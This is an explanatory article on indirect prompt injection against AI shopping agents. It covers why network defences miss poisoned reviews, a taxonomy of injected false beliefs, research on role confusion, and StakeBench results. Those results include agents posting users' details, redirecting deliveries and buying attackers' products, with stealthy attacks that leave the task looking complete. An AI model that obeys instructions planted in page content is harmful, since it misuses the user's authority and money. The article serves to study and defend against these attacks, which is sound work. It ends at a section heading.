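# Prompt injection against AI shopping agents, and why network defences do not stop it

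## How an AI shopping agent reads, decides and pays

An AI shopping agent searches for goods, compares them and buys them for a user. It operates websites as a person would, or calls the software interfaces that shops offer to other programs. A large language model chooses what to do. It takes in a sequence of text and images and produces text, which ordinary software around the model turns into clicks, form entries and payments.

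To compare kettles, a shopping agent has to read what strangers have written about them, including sellers' listings, customers' reviews, and buying guides from whoever runs the website. Prompt injection exploits this dependence. The term covers any text that gets a language model to follow instructions its user or developer did not give, and a shopping agent can encounter such text in an ordinary product review. The attacker doesn't need a password or a server flaw. Firewalls miss the attack because the agent requests the page itself and the page arrives over a normal connection.

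### The loop and the context

A shopping agent works in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. The notation here comes from *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents StakeBench, a set of test attacks on shopping agents in a simulated shop.

A user gives the agent a task, $x$. At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as the HTML code of a page or a screenshot of it, and responds with an action $a_t$, such as clicking a link or typing into a box. It picks the action from the history

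$$h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_t\}$$

which holds the task together with every observation and action so far. Writing $\mathcal{A}$ for the agent, $a_t = \mathcal{A}(h_t)$. The action changes something in the environment $\mathcal{E}$ (a page opens, the basket gains an item), the agent observes the result as $o_{t+1}$, and the loop continues until the agent finishes or gives up. The whole run, $\tau = \{o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T\}$, is the trajectory.

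The model receives the history as its context, the single sequence of text and images it uses to decide the next action. (A real context also holds the developer's standing instructions, which the notation leaves out.) The user's request takes up a sentence or two of that sequence, and page content soon fills most of the rest. Page content also stays in the history, so a review that the agent read at step 3 is still part of $h_9$, when the agent decides what to put in the basket. Real products differ slightly because they trim or summarise long histories, but they do so to save space, and a stranger's sentence may remain.

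Developers can label which words came from the user and which came from a web page, but Wang and colleagues explain that the agent cannot reliably treat the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data. Both are in $h_t$ and can affect the agent's next action.

### Browsers, shop interfaces and retailers' own assistants

How much strangers can write into the context depends on how the agent reaches the shop.

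Meta's Muse, a consumer agent released in the United States in September 2026, operates a browser. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, where it can open web pages, fill out forms and negotiate. A browser agent can do most of what a person with a mouse can do, on any site that allows it access. Anyone who can put text on a page it opens can write into its context, including sellers, reviewers, forum posters and the owners of sites it finds through search. If the user connects an inbox, anyone who knows the email address can do so too. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), users can let Muse read email without letting it send any. This limits what the agent can do after reading a hostile message, but the message still enters its context.

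Other agents skip the web page and call the shop's interface. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for this. It lets an agent find a merchant's products, fill a cart, pay and follow the order without a custom connection to that merchant (Rijo, *Explaining UCP*, 2026). The agent receives a structured record instead of a page full of advertisements and comments, and it can do only what the interface offers. This leaves an attacker less room, but still some, because the seller writes product titles and descriptions as free text, and the model reads them in the same context as everything else.

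A retailer's own assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, Walmart's Sparky or Home Depot's Magic Apron, mostly works inside one shop. Amazon, however, lists shopping from brands outside its own store among the uses of Rufus, its earlier shopping assistant. *Alexa für Shopping* (Hesse, 2026) describes Amazon's current assistant as a merger of Rufus with Alexa+ that can draw on past orders, personal preferences and earlier conversations. It may therefore hold much more information about the customer than a visiting agent would. Because the retailer controls both the assistant and the shop's pages, it can screen text before the assistant reads it. On a marketplace, though, outside sellers and customers still write much of that text.

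One product can also work in more than one of these ways. Rijo reports that an inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths, one of which sends orders for Shopify stores over UCP. Muse users can connect an account at some partner retailers, while at others the agent navigates the website. GeekRadar points out that users can learn little about which method applies from seeing a familiar name on the partner list. The same request may therefore expose the agent to much more text written by strangers at one shop than at another.

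### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the agent's own input, which changes the task $x$ to $x'$. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads while it works. This changes the environment from $\mathcal{E}$ to $\mathcal{E}'$ but leaves the user's request unchanged.

For shopping, indirect injection is the bigger worry. Shoppers type their own requests and have no reason to sabotage them, so a direct attacker must first find a way to alter the request the agent receives, while an indirect attacker only has to post something. Wang and colleagues therefore use direct injection as a reference condition that deliberately gives the attacker stronger access. Their indirect attackers control only reviews, the ratings attached to them, and sellers' product information, as participants in a real marketplace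 do. They can't alter the platform, the developer's instructions, the agent's code or the browser's state. These attacks still reached their goal in roughly 42% to 69% of attacked runs.

Misleading text becomes prompt injection when the model takes a new instruction from it, such as to favour one brand whatever the user asked for. A fake review that only praises a bad kettle is ordinary deception, which also works on people. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because an emphatic recommendation can sway a model looking for the "best" kettle without anyone being able to tell whether the model treated it as an instruction or as evidence.

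Both forms of the attack are older than the current shopping agents. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble identified the weakness and reported it to OpenAI as "command injection". The same month a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model were open to something like SQL injection, an older attack in which a program runs a visitor's input as a database command, and called the idea prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison independently used the same name that September and made it popular. The typical early attack was direct, and its victim was a developer who had given the model a fixed instruction, such as to translate whatever the user typed. The user typed something that overrode that instruction. In February 2023 *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, described the indirect form and reported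 successful attacks on several systems, including GPT-4. In an indirect attack the victim can be the user, and the attacker can be someone who wrote a web page and never touches the user's device.

### Buying a kettle

Suppose a user tells a browser agent, "Buy me a quiet electric kettle for under $60 that arrives by Friday." This request is $x$. The agent shops on a marketplace with many sellers and pays through a wallet that requires the user's approval.

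1. The agent searches for electric kettles. The results page holds titles that sellers wrote and star ratings that customers gave, so strangers' text enters the context with the very first observation.
2. It opens four listings. Each adds a description, a table of specifications and photographs, all from the seller. An agent that works from screenshots also takes in any words inside the pictures.
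3. None of the sellers gives a noise level, so the agent opens the reviews. More strangers' text enters, this time from customers.
4. It leaves the marketplace to look for a noise test and opens a buying guide. Anybody might own that site.
5. It chooses a kettle and puts it in the basket. No new text from strangers enters at this step, but everything from steps 1 to 4 bears on the choice.
6. At checkout it fills in the address and picks a delivery date. The page is mostly the marketplace's own, though the seller's product title comes along with the item.
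7. It hands over to the user, who looks at the order and the total, picks a card and approves. The wallet passes on a payment token in place of the card number.
8. A confirmation arrives, and perhaps a message from the seller. If the agent is tracking the delivery it reads these too, and strangers' text enters once more.

Step 7 follows OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet as Steele (2026) describes it in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The wallet's security check can be a face or fingerprint scan. Some payment schemes add a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user authorised.

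The approval step helps the user catch obvious errors, since someone who asked for a $60 kettle will notice a toaster or a total of $140. Injected text also can't get the agent to reveal the card number, because the agent never sees it. The approval screen gives much less protection against a bad choice that looks like a good one. If a review at step 3 steered the agent away from a quieter kettle at $45, the user might see a kettle at $58, arriving on Thursday, with every visible detail fitting the request. To catch the problem, the user would have to redo the comparison they had delegated to the agent. GeekRadar similarly notes that, even without an attacker, an order for the wrong shoe size can show the right price and look plausible.

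The user probably won't see the hostile text. Microsoft (2026) advertises its Copilot assistant as a way to get the highlights of reviews without reading thousands of them, so the model may be the only reader of the review that contains the attack.

Steps 1 to 6 run with much less supervision. According to Rijo, Muse has a second program, Sentinel, which must approve anything the agent sends to the internet and determines when to prompt the user. But opening a listing or adding a kettle to a basket is ordinary shopping, and prompting the user about each click would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

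### Shopping agents in late 2026

Muse is probably the most visible consumer agent that can buy things. It had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026), and it reached the UK later that month. OpenAI announced its rival personal agents, called dots, on September 29. It gave them a way to pay on November 13 with ChatGPT Wallet, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI had made an earlier attempt with "Instant Checkout", which it launched in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (Inquisitr, 2026).

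Google has added a shopping cart that takes payment to its search engine and Gemini app in the US (Constantin, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*, October 2026). Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart joined at launch (Rijo, *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*, 2026). US users can also let Gemini's task mode pay by card through Visa and Mastercard tokens (Rijo, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, 2026).

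Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) notes, while other retailers let them in. Shopify decided to open its merchants' stores to the Muse agent, which Amazon blocks (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*).

The sums AI agents spend are still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Stripe, whose Link wallet is one of the ways Muse pays, recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025, so the agents' share was roughly 0.05%. Stripe is only one payment company, but *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that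 also found a small share, with AI assistants accounting for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

People use AI to look for products far more than to pay for them. In *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, Bisaha (2026) reported a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend. According to Wahba, 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle a transaction for them.

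Caution is somewhat justified even when nobody is attacking. In autumn 2026 Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, and that many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask. A wrong purchase is therefore weak evidence of prompt injection, and an experiment has to compare attacked runs with clean ones to show that the attack caused the error.

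Most of the big new agents may not buy anything without asking the user. Meta says that each Muse purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. The clearest exception is Amazon's Auto Buy, which tracks an item's price and orders the item automatically when the price drops, according to Godwin's *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* (2026). Google's *4 ways to use AI for easier Black Friday and Cyber Monday* describes a related feature, in which the shopper tracks a product in a chosen colour and size and can have Google complete the purchase on the merchant's site once the price falls within budget. In both cases the shopper has already picked the product and the software is waiting for the price to change,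 so a hostile review can influence very little.

OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). In the kettle example, the user would then give approval at the start, before the agent has read any listings, instead of at step 7.

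## Why network defences let injected text through

Suppose an attacker with an ordinary customer account posts a review of the $58 kettle on the marketplace in the kettle example, and the review contains text that gets the agent to treat that kettle as the one it must buy. The agent reads the review at step 3 and orders the kettle at step 7. Most of the controls that people have in mind when they call an online purchase secure operate between the posting of the review and the payment.

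Many of these are network perimeter defences, such as firewalls, traffic filters and login checks, which control who and what may enter or leave a network. They check the address at the other end of a connection, the form of the data and the identity of whoever is asking. In theory, a poisoned review can pass all of these checks, because the harm comes from how the model interprets its sentences, and the review can still come from a permitted address and author in a permitted form. Following the review through each control in turn is one way to test this argument.

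### The purchase, control by control

The attacker first logs in to the marketplace. They pass the login check because it verifies that the person controls the account, and the attacker opened the account themselves. If the shop accepts reviews only from buyers, the attacker also has to pay for a product, such as a kettle.

The review then reaches the shop's web application filter, which searches incoming requests for signs of known attacks, such as fragments of database commands or scripts. A review in plain English has none. The nearest older attack is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which someone posts a script on a harmless site and it runs in the next visitor's browser. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls the agent version cross-site prompting and explains why the defences against XSS don't carry over. The attacker posts ordinary language or an image instead of code, a program that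 sanitizes visitors' posts can't tell instructions from data, and nobody can seal outside content off from the agent's context. Even if the shop blocks XSS completely, so that the browser displays the review as harmless text, the agent will still read that text.

The shop could also block suspicious phrases. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

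Next the agent requests the page. A firewall checks the connection's addresses and ports, and whether incoming data belongs to a connection opened from inside the network. An address filter compares the domain with a list of known malicious sites. The page passes both checks because the agent requested it and the domain belongs to a well-known marketplace. With a cloud agent such as Muse, the page doesn't pass through the user's own firewall, since the home network carries only the conversation with the agent.

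The shop encrypts the connection with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. TLS verifies that the server holds a valid certificate for its domain, stops outsiders from reading the page in transit, and detects any changes to it along the way. But the review was already part of the page when the shop sent it, so TLS protects the attacker's words along with everything else. It also hides them from any firewall that doesn't decrypt the traffic. A company can install a proxy that does decrypt it, but the proxy then has to do the job of a text classifier and determine whether a sentence in a review is addressed to an agent, and its place on the network doesn't help with that.

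Text from strangers is just as untrusted when it comes through the shop's software interface, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026). The attack is possible even if the website's operator is honest and the site's code works as intended, as the paper assumes.

At checkout the shop checks the user's login, and the agent has a valid session because the user gave it one. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the assumption behind such checks in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey). A system verifies an identity once, grants it fixed permissions, and expects whoever holds them to behave predictably from then on. Agents don't fit this assumption well. In the paper's example, an agent with permission to read email might summarise meeting notes or find password-reset links, depending on the text it has taken in. The kettle agent has the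 same permissions at step 7 as at step 1, even though it has since read four listings, many reviews and a stranger's buying guide.

Fraud checks, which come last, typically estimate whether someone other than the cardholder is paying, using signals such as the device, the delivery address, the amount and past purchases. Here the cardholder approved the order, the kettle is going to the cardholder's home, and $58 is an ordinary amount. The agent's cloud machine may look unusual to a fraud model, but it would look just as unusual on a purchase with no injected text. Even a payment to the attacker can look normal. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) describes a service listing that posed as marketplace policy and got agents to redirect a payment. The transaction went through with valid signatures and an ordinary-looking audit trail.

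### The confused deputy

All of these checks pass because the agent is authorised to buy a kettle with the user's money. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short essay about an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write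 to that file, found that it was, and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame, because the code that wrote the output was correct at first and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Making the compiler check for the billing file's name would not have been enough, since the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. When it opened a file, it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using.

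Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so they can't trick the compiler into writing there.

The shopping agent holds the user's session and has access to the user's wallet, but anyone who can write on a page it reads can influence what it does. When it clicks "buy", nothing in the click shows whether the user's request or a review on the page led to it.

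Hardy's fix is harder to apply to a shopping agent. The compiler received the attacker's input in a known slot, the file name, so its designers could attach the right authority to that slot. The review can affect any decision the agent makes, so it has no such slot. For similar reasons, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A capability for this purchase would also have to identify the kettle, but the user left that choice to the agent. A capability for "a quiet kettle under $60" would cover the attacker's kettle too.

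### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't transfer

David C wrote the NCSC post because many security professionals assumed that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which they know how to fix. The names are similar, and both attacks get a system to treat data as instructions. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in, for example, a shop's search box. The shop's program builds a database query from whatever the visitor types. If it pastes the text straight into the query, a visitor can type something that ends the search term early, and the database will run the rest as a command. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a query with a gap in it. The database works out what command to run before the visitor's text fills the gap, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only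 as a value to compare with product names.

A language model has no equivalent of that gap. Instructions and web pages reach it together in its context, a sequence of tokens $c$, and it produces its output $y$ one token at a time:

$$p(y \mid c) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid c, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Every factor depends on the whole of $c$. Developers can add labels that mark where the web content starts, but the labels are also tokens in $c$. These labels can make the model much less likely to obey a sentence in a review, but they can't rule it out. The model also always receives the stranger's text before it settles on a command.

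David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and advises making attacks less likely and less damaging. David C also advises considering whether a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk should use a language model at all. Timing is another worry, because SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used SQL, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults.

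This argument is about what can be guaranteed, so it can't be used to estimate how often attacks work. Some of the models Louck tested refused the payment redirect every time. A model can behave as if it had a boundary between instructions and data, but nobody can guarantee that it will do so on the next page.

Shi and colleagues try to prove a stronger claim, that no procedure can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions on all inputs. Their argument uses Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of analysing programs. I don't think this kind of result should worry shoppers.

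The same limit applies to ordinary programs. Engineers secure them by restricting what they can do, without having to predict everything they might do. If a shop's interface has no function for changing a password, an agent that uses only that interface can't change one, whatever it has read.

A perfect boundary between instructions and data would not fully solve the problem. In the parameterised query, the visitor's text affects only one comparison, but reviews are supposed to affect a shopping agent's decision in many ways. For example, a report that a kettle's lid leaks should count against that kettle.

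Whether a sentence is an instruction can also depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That line is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is content to report if the user asked for a summary. A network filter usually has the page without the user's request, so it lacks information it needs to tell the two cases apart.

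### Four false beliefs

Published attacks vary widely in wording, but most fit one of four patterns, defined by the false belief they plant. Here, an agent "believes" that a reviewer works for the marketplace if it acts as though the reviewer does, whether or not models have beliefs in the way people do.

| The agent acts as if | Usual surfaces |
|---|---|
| the task has an extra step | reviews, comments, pop-ups |
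| the writer has authority | reviews, service listings, tool descriptions |
| safety rules don't apply here | hidden page text, adverts |
| the product or seller is something it is not | listing data, ratings, images, tool descriptions, copied shops |

Injected text can add a step to the task the user requested. In Villa and Tan's example, a user asks an agent to order a bow, and a review on the product page gets it to post the user's card details in a reply. *MetaPI* (2026) calls this goal action injection and notes that the agent may still complete the original task. If it does, the user receives the right bow and has no reason to suspect anything. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) notes that pop-ups can also add a step by presenting a click as part of the task.

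The extra step can also be saving something to the agent's memory. Chang and colleagues warn that a stored rule may later enter the context as trusted guidance, so deleting the original review wouldn't remove the rule. This matters more for assistants that remember a customer's preferences.

**Authority.** *SoK*, a survey by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), summarises how AI companies rank the parts of a context. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and web pages and tool outputs have no authority. An attacker can write text that claims a higher rank, for instance by posing as the user, or can imitate the formatting of a trusted message. Examples include Louck's fake marketplace policy and the spoofed platform notices in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Shopping sites suit this attack because real marketplace notices appear on the same pages as reviews. Attackers can also use tool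 descriptions, the short texts an agent reads to learn what a piece of software does. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, treats these descriptions as untrusted by default.

Some injected text presents the situation as a game, a simulation or a special mode in which the normal rules don't apply. The technique comes partly from jailbreaking, which targets a model's safety training to obtain content it would otherwise refuse to produce. Someone attacking a shopping agent is more likely to want it to skip a confirmation. That gains the attacker nothing if the wallet's software requires a fingerprint, because that check runs regardless of what the model has read.

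Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a related case on a page selling "military glasses". Hidden text falsely claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert, implying that no further check was necessary. This was apparently meant to get the advert past an AI system that reviews adverts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a deployed system.

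An attacker can misrepresent a product or seller through a title, a rating or a picture. Wang and colleagues added false promotional cues to one product's photo, changing nothing else, and agents chose that product far more often. Other researchers have computed slight changes to a page's appearance that steer an agent working from screenshots, but their method requires access to the agent's internals, which an ordinary seller wouldn't have.

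An attacker can copy an entire shop website. The closest published case in Unit 42's collection is a phishing site that imitated a well-known betting platform and used injected text to get AI systems to recommend it.

Real attacks often mix these patterns. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 8,663 attack texts by how they were built. In the part drawn from published benchmarks, the median text combined two of their six classes, and only 38.3% used just one. The most common pair was a manipulated instruction and a faked source. This corresponds only loosely to an extra step backed by false authority, because their classes describe how the text is built, and some of them, such as disguising the words, can support any of the four beliefs. Their collection of indirect attacks also leans towards email assistants, so we can't tell from it which patterns are most common in shops.

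### How models represent who is speaking

False authority can work even though the software around the model can usually identify where each piece of text came from. The software tags each piece with its role, such as a user's message or a tool's output, and a review arrives under the tool tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the style of a text affects how models internally represent its role more than the tags do.

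Ye and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a token's role from the model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the tags. Then they put messages written by real users under tool tags. If the tags determined which role the model assigned to the text, the probes should have given the user role almost no probability. Across four models, that probability stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. The researchers call this role confusion.

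The researchers also tested whether role confusion predicts successful attacks. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most like user text.

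This is decent evidence that correct labels aren't enough. It is weaker evidence that role confusion makes the attacks succeed, because wording that makes a command look like user text might also make it more persuasive in some other way. The researchers did control for the role the surrounding text claimed, and the probe's reading still predicted success. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the task was stealing a file, so we don't know how far the numbers apply to a commercial shopping agent.

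### False claims without commands

A seller doesn't have to give the agent any instruction. The listing can just call a loud kettle quiet.

Damianakis and Psounis's definition of prompt injection excludes such ordinary deception, because the agent is still following the user's instruction but has bad information. Villa and Tan similarly treat fake reviews that promote a product as a moderation problem for the platform, one that predates web agents.

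Such claims arguably count as injection, because the user loses just as much and the attacker uses the same review form. Wang and colleagues class their altered product photo as a visual injection, although its false cues were promotional. The effect is also large enough to make these claims hard to dismiss.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications. They added one sentence to one product, such as a claim about its popularity, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models, on headphones and coffee machines. When the prices were equal, models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for six of the cues, but the price increase needed to offset those cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the highest figure applied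 to kettles, a model would choose a $54.63 kettle with the added sentence as often as an identical $45 kettle without it.

None of those sentences contained a command, and accurate cues could work too. One comparison stated the same return rate as either the share of buyers who keep the product or the share who send it back, and the "keep" wording produced one of the largest premiums. The exact premiums may not hold for current agents, because the study mainly used GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026, and the models answered a single question instead of browsing a shop.

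Editing a tool's description can have a similar effect. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Faghih and colleagues in which edits such as assertive wording and claims that the tool was actively maintained made two models use it more than ten times as often.

It seems best to treat false claims and prompt injection separately, mainly because they need different defences. Restricting an agent's actions can stop it from posting card details in a reply. It can't stop a false claim about noise from affecting the agent's choice, because the agent is supposed to use information about noise. The distinction may not always be clear, however. Ye and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that an enthusiastic product page could make the model more enthusiastic, and so more inclined to recommend a purchase.

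### What perimeter controls can still stop

Address blocking can stop an attack when the hostile text is on a site that the agent has no need to visit. If a filter blocks the scam glasses page or the imitation betting site, its text never enters the agent's context. Palo Alto Networks sells such filters, so it has an interest in recommending them. They should still work for sites already on the blocklist, but a new domain gets through until somebody reports it.

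A stricter option is to let the agent visit only a few named shops. This would block copied shops and, in the kettle example, the unknown buying guide at step 4. But the agent could no longer look elsewhere for a noise test, which it needed because none of the sellers gave a noise level.

Limits on outbound traffic can stop some data theft. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, describes a leak in which the agent's output includes an image whose web address contains the stolen information. The software displaying the output requests the image, and the request delivers the information to the attacker's server. A rule that allows requests only to approved domains would block that request. The rule fails if the attacker collects the data through the shop itself, because the shop's domain is approved. In Villa and Tan's example, the card details go into a reply to a review.

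Louck notes that a list of permitted payment destinations would be a further safeguard against payment redirection, and that none of the three commerce platforms in the study had one by default. The check has to cover the recipient because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a payment that the system expected can still go to the wrong account. Louck also built a set of protocol checks that stopped most of the attacks that work regardless of the model, but these checks did not cover attacks that manipulate the model through a poisoned description.

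The poisoned kettle review gets past all of these. The marketplace has to be on the list of permitted sites, or the agent can't shop there. The review comes from the same domain as the price and the delivery date, and the order goes back to that domain. The money goes to the marketplace, and the total is under $60. All of these details would be the same for the kettle the agent would otherwise have bought, so a network control can't use them to detect the attack. The two orders name different kettles, but the user left that choice to the agent.

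## Experiments in simulated shops

Since the network lets the poisoned kettle review through, the outcome depends on the agent that reads it. Researchers mostly study this step in simulated shops, because a hostile review in a real shop could mislead customers. A simulated shop also lets them repeat the same purchase with and without the attack. The work is fairly cheap, as Wang and colleagues spent about $850 on model access for all of StakeBench, including discarded runs.

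### StakeBench's shop and attacks

StakeBench runs in OneStopMarket, a working web shop from a collection of test sites called WebArena. An agent can search the catalogue, read reviews, fill a cart, check out and manage its orders. The customers, addresses and payment details are fictional.

The attacker has only the access of an ordinary reviewer or seller, and in the main experiment every indirect attack arrives through reviews and the ratings attached to them. Wang and colleagues wrote 13 indirect attack templates and nine direct ones. A template fixes the attacker's goal and cover story but leaves blanks for the product. Filling in each template for 12 product categories gave 264 cases, and the researchers ran every case three times on four combinations of agent and model:

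$$(13 + 9) \times 12 \times 3 \times 4 = 3{,}168 \text{ runs}$$

Of these runs, 1,872 tested indirect injection.

Some templates are meant to harm the user by getting the agent to post order details or a home address in public, buy a different product, or change the delivery address. Others target sellers, for instance by getting the agent to leave a bad rating or cancel a purchase. Wang and colleagues also class duplicate orders as harm to sellers, though the user would pay for the extra items. One template is meant to trap the agent in a loop, with each product's reviews sending it to another product.

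The researchers kept templates that were realistic, distinct and easy to score, and discarded many others after trial runs. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 for the trials and left both out of the main experiment, so they didn't tune the attacks to the models they tested. The success rates still come from 13 chosen attacks, and a different choice could have changed the averages a lot.

### Success rates by agent and model

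A run counts towards the attack success rate only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal through an action in the shop. If the attacker wanted a cancellation, for example, the agent had to remove the item, not just recommend removing it. The task deviation rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attack materially disrupted the user's own task. It doesn't apply to direct injection, which replaces the user's task.

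| Agent | Model | Attack success, indirect | Task deviation, indirect | Attack success, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 79.01% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 85.80% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 92.28% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 76.85% |

NanoBrowser is a browser extension that divides planning and navigation between separate modules, while BrowserUse runs everything in one loop. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate of indirect attacks by about 27 points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on BrowserUse. Wang and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the combination of agent and model, so testing the model alone won't predict it.

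The two models nearly tied on BrowserUse but fell for different attacks. Depending on the template, attacks succeeded in 0% to 100% of runs against GPT-5 and 11% to 86% against Gemini. Across both agents, GPT-5 bought the attacker's product in 130 of 144 runs of the two templates that promoted a different product, but complied in only one of 144 runs of the two that tried to get private details posted in public. Gemini bought the attacker's product in 92 runs and leaked the details in 49.

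Wang and colleagues write that the agents did not reliably resist any of the attackers' goals. That is true of the four combinations taken together, but GPT-5 resisted disclosure almost completely.

Permission probably explains part of this pattern. No user had asked for their address to appear in a review, but in at least some of the substitution tests, the user had told the agent that it could buy something else if the reviews recommended it. An agent that then buys another kettle because a review praises it is arguably following its instructions too trustingly.

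An injection's cover story also affects how often it works. Of two templates that tried to get the agent to change the delivery address, one worked in 3% of runs and the other in 89% with GPT-5 on BrowserUse. The average success rate over 13 templates is therefore a poor guide to how often a new one would work.

### Four outcomes of an attack

Wang and colleagues sort runs into four outcomes, by whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's task, because either can happen without the other.

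| | User's task completed | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack failed | Robust behaviour | Misaligned disruption |
| Attack succeeded | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |

In the kettle example, stealthy parasitism could mean that the agent orders the right kettle but also posts the user's address under its listing. If the attacker wanted to sell a rival kettle but only made the agent buy nothing, the result is misaligned disruption. If the attacker wanted three separate orders for the same kettle and the agent placed them, that would be a compounded failure.

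The paper places each of the attackers' goals on a chart of the two rates, but the rates also give a minimum for the share of stealthy runs. If $S$ is the event that the attack succeeds and $D$ the event that the task is disrupted, then

$$P(S \text{ and not } D) \geq P(S) - P(D)$$

With GPT-5 on BrowserUse, for example, one duplicate-order template succeeded in 66.67% of runs and disrupted the user's task in 13.89%, so at least 52.78% of runs were stealthy, meaning the attack succeeded without disrupting the task. Repeating this subtraction for every template and combination, with negative differences counted as zero, shows that at least about 35% of all indirect runs were stealthy. Attacks succeeded in about 54% of indirect runs, so at least 65% of the successful attacks left the user's task intact.

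This figure depends on what counts as intact. Under the scoring rules for one of the substitution templates, buying the attacker's product completes the task, because the user had allowed an alternative. "Stealthy" attacks therefore include both leaking an address while placing the correct order and ordering the wrong kettle. A check that only tests whether the agent finished its task would miss both.

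Attacks on users were generally less disruptive than attacks on sellers. They succeeded in about half of runs on each agent and disrupted the task in about 19%. Attacks on sellers succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the task in 35% to 39%.

Agents also fail without an attack, so the researchers repeated 60 of the cases in the unmodified shop for comparison. Task deviation was 16 to 27 points higher under attack, depending on the combination, so the attacks caused much of the disruption. A third measure was the rate of erratic behaviour, such as endless loops or false claims that a product didn't exist. It was 28.85% for Gemini on BrowserUse and below 10% for the other three combinations.

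### What made an attack more likely to work

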